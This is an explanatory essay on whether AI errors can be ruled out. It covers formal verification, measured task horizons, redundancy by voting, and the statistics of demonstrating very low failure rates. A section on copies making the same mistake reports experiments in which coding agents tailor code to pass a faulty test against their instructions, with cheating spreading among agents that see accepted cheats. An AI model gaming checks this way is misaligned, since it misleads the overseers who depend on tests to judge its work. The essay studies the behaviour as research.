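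The world model here does not predict the weather. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model need not be complete but should, where feasible, be cautious, allowing for more than will actually happen. On a typical day, the inflow might be only 10 cubic metres a second, and keeping the gates closed for six hours would be safe, but the verifier would still reject the plan. If a storm brought in 80 cubic metres a second, the level could pass 10 metres during an approved plan, even though the proof contained no mistake.

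The word "guaranteed" covers several kinds of assurance in this framework. The verifier may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. If engineers estimate that the inflow exceeds 50 cubic metres a second in at most one hour in 10,000, the five-hour plan has at most a 0.05% chance of failing. This bound does not rule out failure, and it is only as reliable as the estimate.

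Dalrymple and colleagues also grade each component by how much assurance it provides. The grades for world models range from having no model, through trained simulators that nobody can inspect and models that experts have audited, to models proven to correctly simplify the laws of physics. The grades for verification range from informal testing, through various bounds, to formal proof. A system could therefore belong to the guaranteed-safe family and still have a known chance of causing harm.

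In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop this approach. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would check AI systems' actions against mathematical models of particular settings, such as electricity grids and clinical trials. These settings are narrower than the open-ended range of tasks that general competence requires, and engineers already have models of many of them.

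### Proofs about neural networks

A checker usually examines one output at a time. Proving once that the network producing the outputs is safe would be more convenient, and this is possible in principle because a network is a fixed calculation. In a common design, each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and replaces any negative total with zero.

A verifier can compute the range of values that each unit in a network might produce. Suppose a network takes an input x between 0 and 1. One unit outputs x, another outputs 1 − x, and the network adds the two, so the result is always 1. But a verifier that bounds each unit separately computes only that both lie between 0 and 1, which puts their sum between 0 and 2. If the specification requires the output to stay at or below 1.5, the verifier has to abstain, even though the network meets the specification.

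The checker can get a tighter bound by splitting the problem. If x is between 0 and 0.5, the first unit is at most 0.5 and the second at most 1, so the sum is at most 1.5. The same bound holds for the other half, which completes the proof. In a large network, the number of pieces can double repeatedly. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying such properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all networks.

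Researchers also verified networks of 300 units each from a prototype system for preventing collisions between aircraft. One property they proved was that, over a certain range of distances and speeds, the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This guarantee covers infinitely many inputs in a dangerous situation. The researchers could state it precisely because the network had only five inputs, such as speed and distance, each with a clear meaning.

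Later tools can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but they usually prove something much more limited. A typical result is that no tiny change to the pixels of one photograph will change the network's label for it. This does not establish that the label is right, or that the network will label the next photograph correctly. Nobody has a formal specification of which arrangements of pixels show a cat.

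In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published a method that works for larger networks. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the label the network gives most often. They certified correct labels for 49% of images in ImageNet, a standard test, against any change below a small, stated size. Each certificate relies on a random sample, so it holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

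In December 2025, Tarun Suresh and colleagues introduced BEAVER, a method that puts lower and upper limits on the probability that a language model's reply to a given prompt will satisfy a rule. The rule must be one that stays broken however the text continues, such as "never include an email address". BEAVER explores the tree of possible replies, starting with the most probable words. Suppose it has found complete replies that obey the rule, with a total probability of 90%, and opening words that already break it, with a total of 2%. The remaining 8% might obey or break the rule, so the model obeys it with a probability between 90% and 98%. Further exploration narrows the range.

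These limits are sound at every stage, unlike an estimate from a sample of replies. Suresh and colleagues report that the limits were 6 to 8 times tighter than those from simpler methods with the same amount of computing. But each result covers a single prompt, and long replies have so many possible continuations that much of the probability may remain unexplored. BEAVER also needs a program that can recognise when a text has broken the rule, and an operator who wants no violations can run that program on every reply and block the ones that fail.

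### What a checker cannot cover

Andrew Dickson objected to guaranteed safe AI in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Like Fetzer, he argued that proofs are about symbols and not about the world. He added that nobody has detailed enough models of the most important dangers, such as engineered diseases. Even with a perfect model of the human body, we would still have to measure the body's starting condition accurately enough to predict what would happen. He also doubted that AI would transform formal verification in time to help.

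The AI-written proofs of 2026 have resolved part of that last doubt, but the rest of the objection still stands because a better theorem prover does not supply the missing facts about cells, bodies or societies.

Supporters can reply that a cautious model may be enough without those facts, as it was for the reservoir. This works when even the worst case the model allows is tolerable, but it helps much less with a system that gives advice. Almost any useful statement could lead some reader to do something harmful, and nobody has a model of people that rules this out. A verifier that allowed for every possible reaction would have to block nearly everything. It could block less by assuming that readers are sensible, but that assumption is sometimes false.

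The verifier can also approve plans that cause harm the specification does not cover. The reservoir's specification limits only the water level, so the verifier would approve a plan to open all the gates at once, even if this flooded a village downstream. Engineers could add a rule about the river, but they may not think of every such danger.

One response is to restrict what the system can do. For instance, the engineers could let the AI move the gates only within the range that operators have used for years. This would also prevent some harms that nobody has listed, but the AI could no longer make an unusual release that would be safe and useful. The engineers could also install a gauge that hands control to a human operator if the inflow exceeds 50 cubic metres a second. The assumption could still turn out to be false, but the gauge may give the operator time to act if it does.

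Each of these measures reduces coverage. Pérez-Acle's theorem shows that a gatekeeper cannot admit every safe plan without admitting some unsafe ones, and practical verifiers may refuse many more safe plans than the theorem requires. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) quantifies this loss for an AI system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters. Suppose the current version is safe with a margin m, and a change of size d can shift its behaviour by at most L × d. Every change smaller than m/L is then safe, so the verifier accepts those changes and refuses all larger ones, however beneficial.

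In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this verifier accepted 35.2% of the safe changes and none of the unsafe ones. The changes involved 147,456 adjustable numbers, and at that size Scrivens could only estimate L. If L is higher than the estimate, some accepted changes might be unsafe. The result held without an estimate only for changes involving up to 17,408 numbers.

A gate that relies on statistical patterns can accept larger changes, but it will sometimes accept an unsafe one. Scrivens considers a case where safe and unsafe changes look fairly similar (two bell curves, one standard deviation apart). A gate strict enough to accept, on average, only one in a million unsafe changes would accept only about 87 in a million safe ones. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 in a million for a verifier, but that figure assumes the verifier can prove half of all safe changes safe.

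How much coverage a general assistant would lose depends on what people ask it to do. If it released only outputs that a sound checker had approved, it could still prove theorems, solve equations and write programs to a precise specification. It would have to decline to summarise a report, because that task has no complete specification.

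## Measured error rates of general AI systems

Nobody has a sound checker for most of what people ask a general assistant to do, so people have to measure its error rate by giving it tasks and counting its mistakes. If some errors are unavoidable in practice, the error rate should level off above zero as systems become more capable; otherwise it should keep falling.

### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tests them on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to attempt most of the same tasks and records how long they take. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. To estimate it, METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length and finds where the curve crosses 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).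 The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

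The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62. The horizons are also uncertain because there are few very long tasks to test models on. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

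An agent can fail a task without making an error, for example by running out of time. Automatic scoring also misses some errors. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole rather than scored by an algorithm.

### From 50% success to 99%

A system that fails half the time is far from error-free, so it would be more useful to know how long a task the model can complete 99% of the time. METR does not report this. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

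Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate it. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, however far it has got. Success rates then fall like the radioactivity of a sample, with the 50% horizon T as the half-life. The chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/T), so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent achieves a success rate p on tasks of length

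t = T × ln(p)/ln(0.5).

If T is 27 hours, the model predicts an 80% success rate on tasks of about 8.7 hours, 99% on tasks of about 23 minutes and 99.9% on tasks of about 2.3 minutes. Ord suggested that this pattern would arise if a long task consists of many subtasks, an agent fails the whole task if it fails any subtask, and agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

The table compares the prediction with METR's 80% horizons. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord, and those for GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 are METR's estimates from February 2026, before the 50% figure came down to about 12 hours.

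| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by constant hazard | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |

The prediction is too optimistic for all three models, and by more than a factor of four for the last. In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis found that every model's risk of failure per minute falls as a task goes on. That analysis adds a number k to the formula, so that the chance of success is 2^(−(t/T)^k). The risk is constant when k is 1 and falls during the task when k is below 1. Estimates of k for AI models cluster around 0.6. At that value, an agent does better than the constant-hazard model predicts on tasks longer than its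 50% horizon, but worse on shorter ones.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation, in which long tasks are harder rather than just longer. It gives the model and the task ratings, as if they were opponents in chess. The model's chance of success is then T/(T + t), where T is its 50% horizon and t is the task's length. This makes the 80% horizon a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, which is almost exactly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but too optimistic for the other two models.

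All three formulas give the same 50% horizon, but for a model with a horizon of 27 hours, their predictions for high success rates differ greatly.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) | Difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 6.8 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 2 seconds | 1.6 minutes |

Nobody has a test made of two-second software tasks, so the bottom row is entirely extrapolated. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Shortening a task within this range therefore does little to prevent failure, whereas all three formulas predict steady improvement.

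Failure also depends heavily on the task. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Mixing easy and hard tasks can by itself make the risk of failure appear to fall over time, because the agents still working after an hour are mostly those with easy tasks.

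### Falling or levelling off

At a fixed task length, failures have become much rarer. An AI system with a one-hour horizon fails half of one-hour tasks. For a system with a 27-hour horizon, the constant-hazard formula predicts a 2.5% failure rate on the same tasks, and the falling-hazard formula predicts 9%. Cutting failures on short tasks to a tenth would require horizons to double 3.3 times under constant hazard, or about 5.5 times under falling hazard with k = 0.6. At the current pace, that would take about 12 months in the first case and 20 in the second. Neither formula includes a minimum failure rate, so failures would keep getting rarer as horizons grew but never reach zero.

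However, a formula with no minimum error rate is not evidence that AI systems have none. If 1% of failures came from something that greater capability does not fix, such as ambiguous instructions, those failures would barely affect the 50% and 80% horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on the subject, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Those improvements should also reduce failures on short tasks, but they have not made success on them certain.

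Success rates are lower in everyday work than the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported how well coding agents performed in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference, the process of running a trained model.

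Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure for 80% success (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks with clear-cut answers, while real work is messier. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible, in which case failures on them are weak evidence about the agents' abilities.

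In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The experiment by Kalai and colleagues showed that models do not reliably avoid errors on short factual questions either, even when they are allowed to abstain.

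These measurements are strong evidence for a modest form of claim (b), that errors have a positive probability in use, but they do not show that the errors are irreducible. In March 2025, the best models failed about half of one-hour tasks, and the lower failure rates of newer models show that much of that failure was avoidable. Showing that an error rate is irreducible would require a reason why no improvement could lower it, such as that the task depends on information the system can't obtain.

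### A million steps without an error

Even a low error rate matters if a task has many steps and each must be right. If a system gets each step right with probability 0.999, its chance of getting 1,000 steps right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a million steps, the chance is less than one in 10⁴³⁰. To have a 95% chance of getting a million steps right, the system would need an error rate of no more than about one in 20 million per step.

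Engineers usually deal with this problem by adding redundancy, so that a single error does no harm. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The aim is to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier experiments had found that the leading models of the time, working alone, usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed completely with more.

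The system divides the puzzle into single moves and makes a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for each one. The model receives the position of the disks, the previous move and a written strategy, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The prompt leaves out the rest of the history because it could confuse the model.

For each move, the system collects answers until one has three more votes than any other. Suppose that a call is right with probability p and that all wrong calls give the same wrong answer. The right answer then wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

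pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If p is 0.999 and the required lead k is 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion votes, and the chance of completing the puzzle is about 99.9%. If k is 2, the wrong answer wins about once in a million votes, and the chance falls to about 35%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

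This calculation assumes that errors on repeated calls are independent. In a trial, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong both times. In the full run, however, some steps were much harder than others. The model got about 10% of answers wrong when they were longer than roughly 700 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 0.1% of shorter answers. The system therefore discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format and called the model again. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting, but the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

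The experiment shows that a long process can succeed even when a component has a persistent error rate. But the puzzle is unusually well suited to the method. The researchers knew in advance how to divide it into steps, each step had one right answer under the supplied strategy, and the position of the disks gave the model all the information it needed. A short ordinary program can also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested whether models could carry out a plan, and left open how to divide up a new task well. Someone reorganising a company's files has no such list of steps, and two good answers may not match word for word, which makes votes harder to count.

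Voting also depends on the right answer being the most common one at every step. If the model is right only 40% of the time at some step and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, the right answer wins 23% of the time when a 3-vote lead is required. Requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win, and with a 10-vote lead the right answer wins less than 2% of the time.

### Copies that make the same mistake

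A simpler form of redundancy is to run three copies of a system and accept the majority answer. If each copy errs 1% of the time and the errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

If all three copies always fail on the same inputs, the majority's error rate stays at 1%. Suppose instead that all copies give the same wrong answer on one input in 1,000, and that the rest of their errors are independent. The majority is then wrong about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as with full independence, and adding more copies can't bring the rate below 0.1%.

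GPT-5's results on METR's tasks suggest that repeated attempts are far from independent. The model always succeeds on about a third of the tasks, never succeeds on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, a single attempt succeeds on about half of all the tasks. Unlimited attempts with a perfect checker would raise this only to about two thirds.

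Copies can also become less independent by reading each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty visible test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to tailor code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that cheated to pass the faulty test therefore violated its specification, even though its code passed the automatic check.

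In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In another, teams shared a record of earlier submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected". When the record included a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. If three agents cheat independently, a majority vote would lower a 7% cheating rate to about 1.4% but raise a 94% rate to about 99%.

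Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat and its verdict also cheated. Cheating could also carry over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the record for a first problem, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, whose record was empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose first record had also been empty.

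Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of cheaters after three further rounds from 30% to 12%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Most of these experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all used programming problems with a faulty test. Models also differed, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The results therefore may not apply to every group of agents, but they show that the error rate of one agent working alone can be a very poor guide to the error rate of a team. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this kind of influence because no call had access to the others'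 votes.

### Rare errors in use, and human error

Some errors are too rare or too unexpected to appear in a benchmark. Suppose an agent with internet access sends a false report to a real website once in every million tasks. A benchmark of 1,000 tasks would have about a 0.1% chance of including this error, but a company whose agents complete ten million tasks a day should expect about ten false reports a day. A single known case would prove that the error happens, but to calculate the error rate, we would also need to know how many tasks the agents completed without one.

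People also make errors, and reliability engineers have long estimated how often. In the 1980s, the ergonomist J. C. Williams published the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which gives typical error rates for broad types of task.

| Type of task | Typical human error rate |
|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 55% |
| Complex, needing a high level of understanding and skill | 16% |
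| Routine, highly practised and quick, needing little skill | 2% |
| Completely familiar and well designed, done by a trained person with time to correct mistakes | 0.04% |

An assessor then adjusts the rate for conditions such as a severe shortage of time, which can multiply it by up to 11. GPT-4.1-mini's error rate of about one in 1,000 on short answers in the Towers of Hanoi falls between the rates in the last two rows. The comparison is rough because the HEART figures are general estimates and nobody has measured people on a million moves of the puzzle.

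METR's data allow a closer comparison, because people and AI systems attempted the same tasks. On Ord's reading of METR's early results, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of around 12 hours. A constant hazard would predict only about 6% at 12 hours, so people's success rates fell more slowly than those of the AI systems. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, but combining results from people with different abilities could also produce this pattern. METR's participants worked quickly and knew less about the projects than regular staff would, so these figures probably understate experienced employees' success rates.

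Human checkers aren't fully independent either. A 1983 handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives formulas for two people whose errors are linked. If each person errs 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both err once in 10,000 times. With the handbook's formula for "high dependence", if one person errs, the probability that the other does too is (1 + 0.01)/2, or about 50%, so both err about once in 200 times.

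## How low a failure rate testing can establish

People can estimate the error rate of a system that fails often by counting its failures. If testing turns up no failures, the true rate may still be above zero. Passing more tests rules out lower failure rates, but ruling out very low ones takes an enormous number of tests.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a clean run is unlikely, so testers who see one can reject every value of p that would have made it less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't reject satisfies

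(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If n trials produce no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is about 1% after 300 clean trials and about one in a million after 3 million. The PAC formula for learning from examples gives the same answer when there is only one candidate rule. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If failures occur during the test, the 95% limit rises to 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

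The 3/n limit is above zero however large n is, so testing can never guarantee that a system is free of errors. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the system would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean run. It does not mean that the system is 95% likely to be good enough, because that also depends on how good it was likely to be before the test.

The rule applies to hours as well as trials. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote a requirement that an airliner should have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even a system that just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But testers would need about 3 billion failure-free hours to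 demonstrate it with 95% confidence, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

### Two papers from 1993

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Such a system fails on average about once every 10 billion hours, so the expected wait for the first failure when testing a single copy is 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces the expected wait to 114 years.

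They then examined possible shortcuts, such as fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix but on only 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it reduces the failure rate less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running time.

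Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each version runs once a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of failing each time. The combined system would fail about once in 90 million hours if the versions fail independently, but its failure rate could be as high as about 1% an hour if they don't. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, much as copies of an AI system often share mistakes. To confirm independence, testers would have to measure how often versions fail together. Those joint failures must be as rare as the target failure rate, so measuring them would take as much testing as before.

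Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that act rarely but are quick to test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure in testing falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. Developers of AI systems have a similar advantage, because they can run thousands of copies at once, but a person or program still has to judge every output. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the method of judging results could be trusted. If a judge misses half of all failures, n trials with no detected failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of only 6/n, instead of 3/n.

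The 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini also answered a question closer to what users want to know. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, how likely is it to run for another t? They treated every failure rate as equally plausible before the test. After the test, the probability density of a rate λ is t₀e^(−λt₀), and a system with that rate survives another t hours with probability e^(−λt). Averaging over all rates gives

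t₀/(t₀ + t).

So a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another 10,000 hours is about 9%, and its chance of lasting another million is 0.1%.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that assuming no prior knowledge was unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about what they have built. But almost all the confidence has to come from that knowledge rather than from testing. In one of their examples, 1,000 hours without failure give an even chance of surviving another million hours only if the engineers already believed, before any testing, that the chance was 46%. Such a belief is also hard to justify from the developers' record. If a method has produced eight ultra-reliable systems in eight attempts, and people knew nothing about the method beforehand, the standard formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) gives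 only a 90% chance that the ninth will succeed.

Aviation authorities had already concluded that nobody could measure such low software failure rates reliably, so they certified software on the basis of good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought good practice gave far less assurance than was needed. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, strongly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software. But, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, the standard also says that testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

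In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that their basic message was still valid. Some requirements had become stricter. A proposed British nuclear reactor needed a protection system that failed at most once in a billion demands, a requirement 100 times stricter than that for an earlier reactor. They also clarified that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing people can do. Some readers had thought they were setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands.

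### What driverless cars have shown

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

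The distances are much greater if the cars do cause some deaths. If their fatality rate were 20% below that of human drivers, testers would have to drive them 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until very many were on the road.

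Driving the 275 million miles is now feasible. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) gave a pace that month of more than 4 million miles a week, at which the total would have passed 275 million in early July.

However, Kalra and Paddock's figure applies only if there have been no deaths, and at least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo car. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the specification covers all fatal crashes or only those the Waymo car caused. If it counts, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and a second fatal crash would raise it to about 578 million.

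The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger because serious crashes are more common. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its figures imply about three such crashes instead of 58. With three crashes in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is about 0.029 per million miles, less than a seventh of the human rate of 0.21.

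This is the company's own analysis, and its figures for human drivers exclude freeways. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently studied about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police.

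The record also covers a series of software versions. Littlewood and Strigini warned that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a worse one. Applying the whole record to the newest version requires assuming that none of the changes made the cars more dangerous.

### Starting from earlier evidence

An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify so many numbers. In 2011, Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and colleagues published a method that avoids this problem, now called conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers supply only a statement they can defend, such as "we are 90% sure that this program has no faults". The method then uses the set of prior beliefs that gives the worst prediction among all those that fit the statement.

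Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that a program has no faults and then run it for t₀ hours without a failure. If the program does have a fault that causes failures at a rate λ, the rate might be low enough to have escaped the test but high enough to cause trouble later. The chance of surviving another t hours is

(0.9 + 0.1e^(−λ(t₀ + t)))/(0.9 + 0.1e^(−λt₀)).

The method uses the value of λ that makes this chance smallest. The table shows the result after 1,000 hours without a failure, next to the prediction from assuming that all failure rates are equally plausible.

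| Further running time | Chance of no failure if all rates were equally plausible | Lowest chance of no failure if engineers were 90% sure of no faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 50% | 97% |
| 10,000 hours | 9% | 93% |
| 1 million hours | 0.1% | 90% |

The prior belief makes a huge difference, but over a million hours the engineers end up with almost exactly the 90% they started with. The test adds very little to that prediction, so they need a good reason for the 90%, such as a machine-checked proof could provide. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Searches for bugs in CompCert and other verified systems have since provided some evidence about this.

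Nobody can start with 90% confidence that a general AI system has no faults, because such systems already make errors at measurable rates. A weaker claim may be defensible. For example, suppose a carmaker has good reason to be 90% sure that its cars' fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability all falls on rates just above the human rate. The odds are then 9 to 1 that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, and each mile without a death improves those odds. After about 76 million such miles, the odds reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence.

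If the carmaker starts out only 50% sure, it needs about 300 million miles, more than the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which uses no prior evidence. The conservative method needs more miles because it assumes the worst about everything the carmaker has not stated, and because it requires a 95% probability that the cars are safe enough, which is a stronger conclusion than the rule of three provides.

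### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Testers can also measure how close a model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and colleagues, estimates how likely a model is to respond to each test query with some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, so testers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful reply even if it would take billions of samples to see it.

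Most queries have a negligible chance of producing the behaviour, so the overall risk depends on the few most likely to produce it. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a set of queries, p, grows predictably with the size of the set. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by roughly the same factor.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-100-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 8 to 6, which multiplies it by 0.75. If the pattern continues, the chance rises to about one in 32,000 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about one in 340 for the worst of a million. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no failures, but extrapolating the trend would have predicted the higher risk at larger scales.

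Jones and colleagues made successful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The forecasts depend on the trend continuing and on later queries coming from the same source. A different kind of query, too rare to appear in the test, could produce the behaviour far more often than forecast.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center compared several methods for estimating how often very small language models would choose a particular next token when given random input. The true frequencies ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured these by running the models on about 4 billion inputs, but allowed each method only about 65,000 runs.

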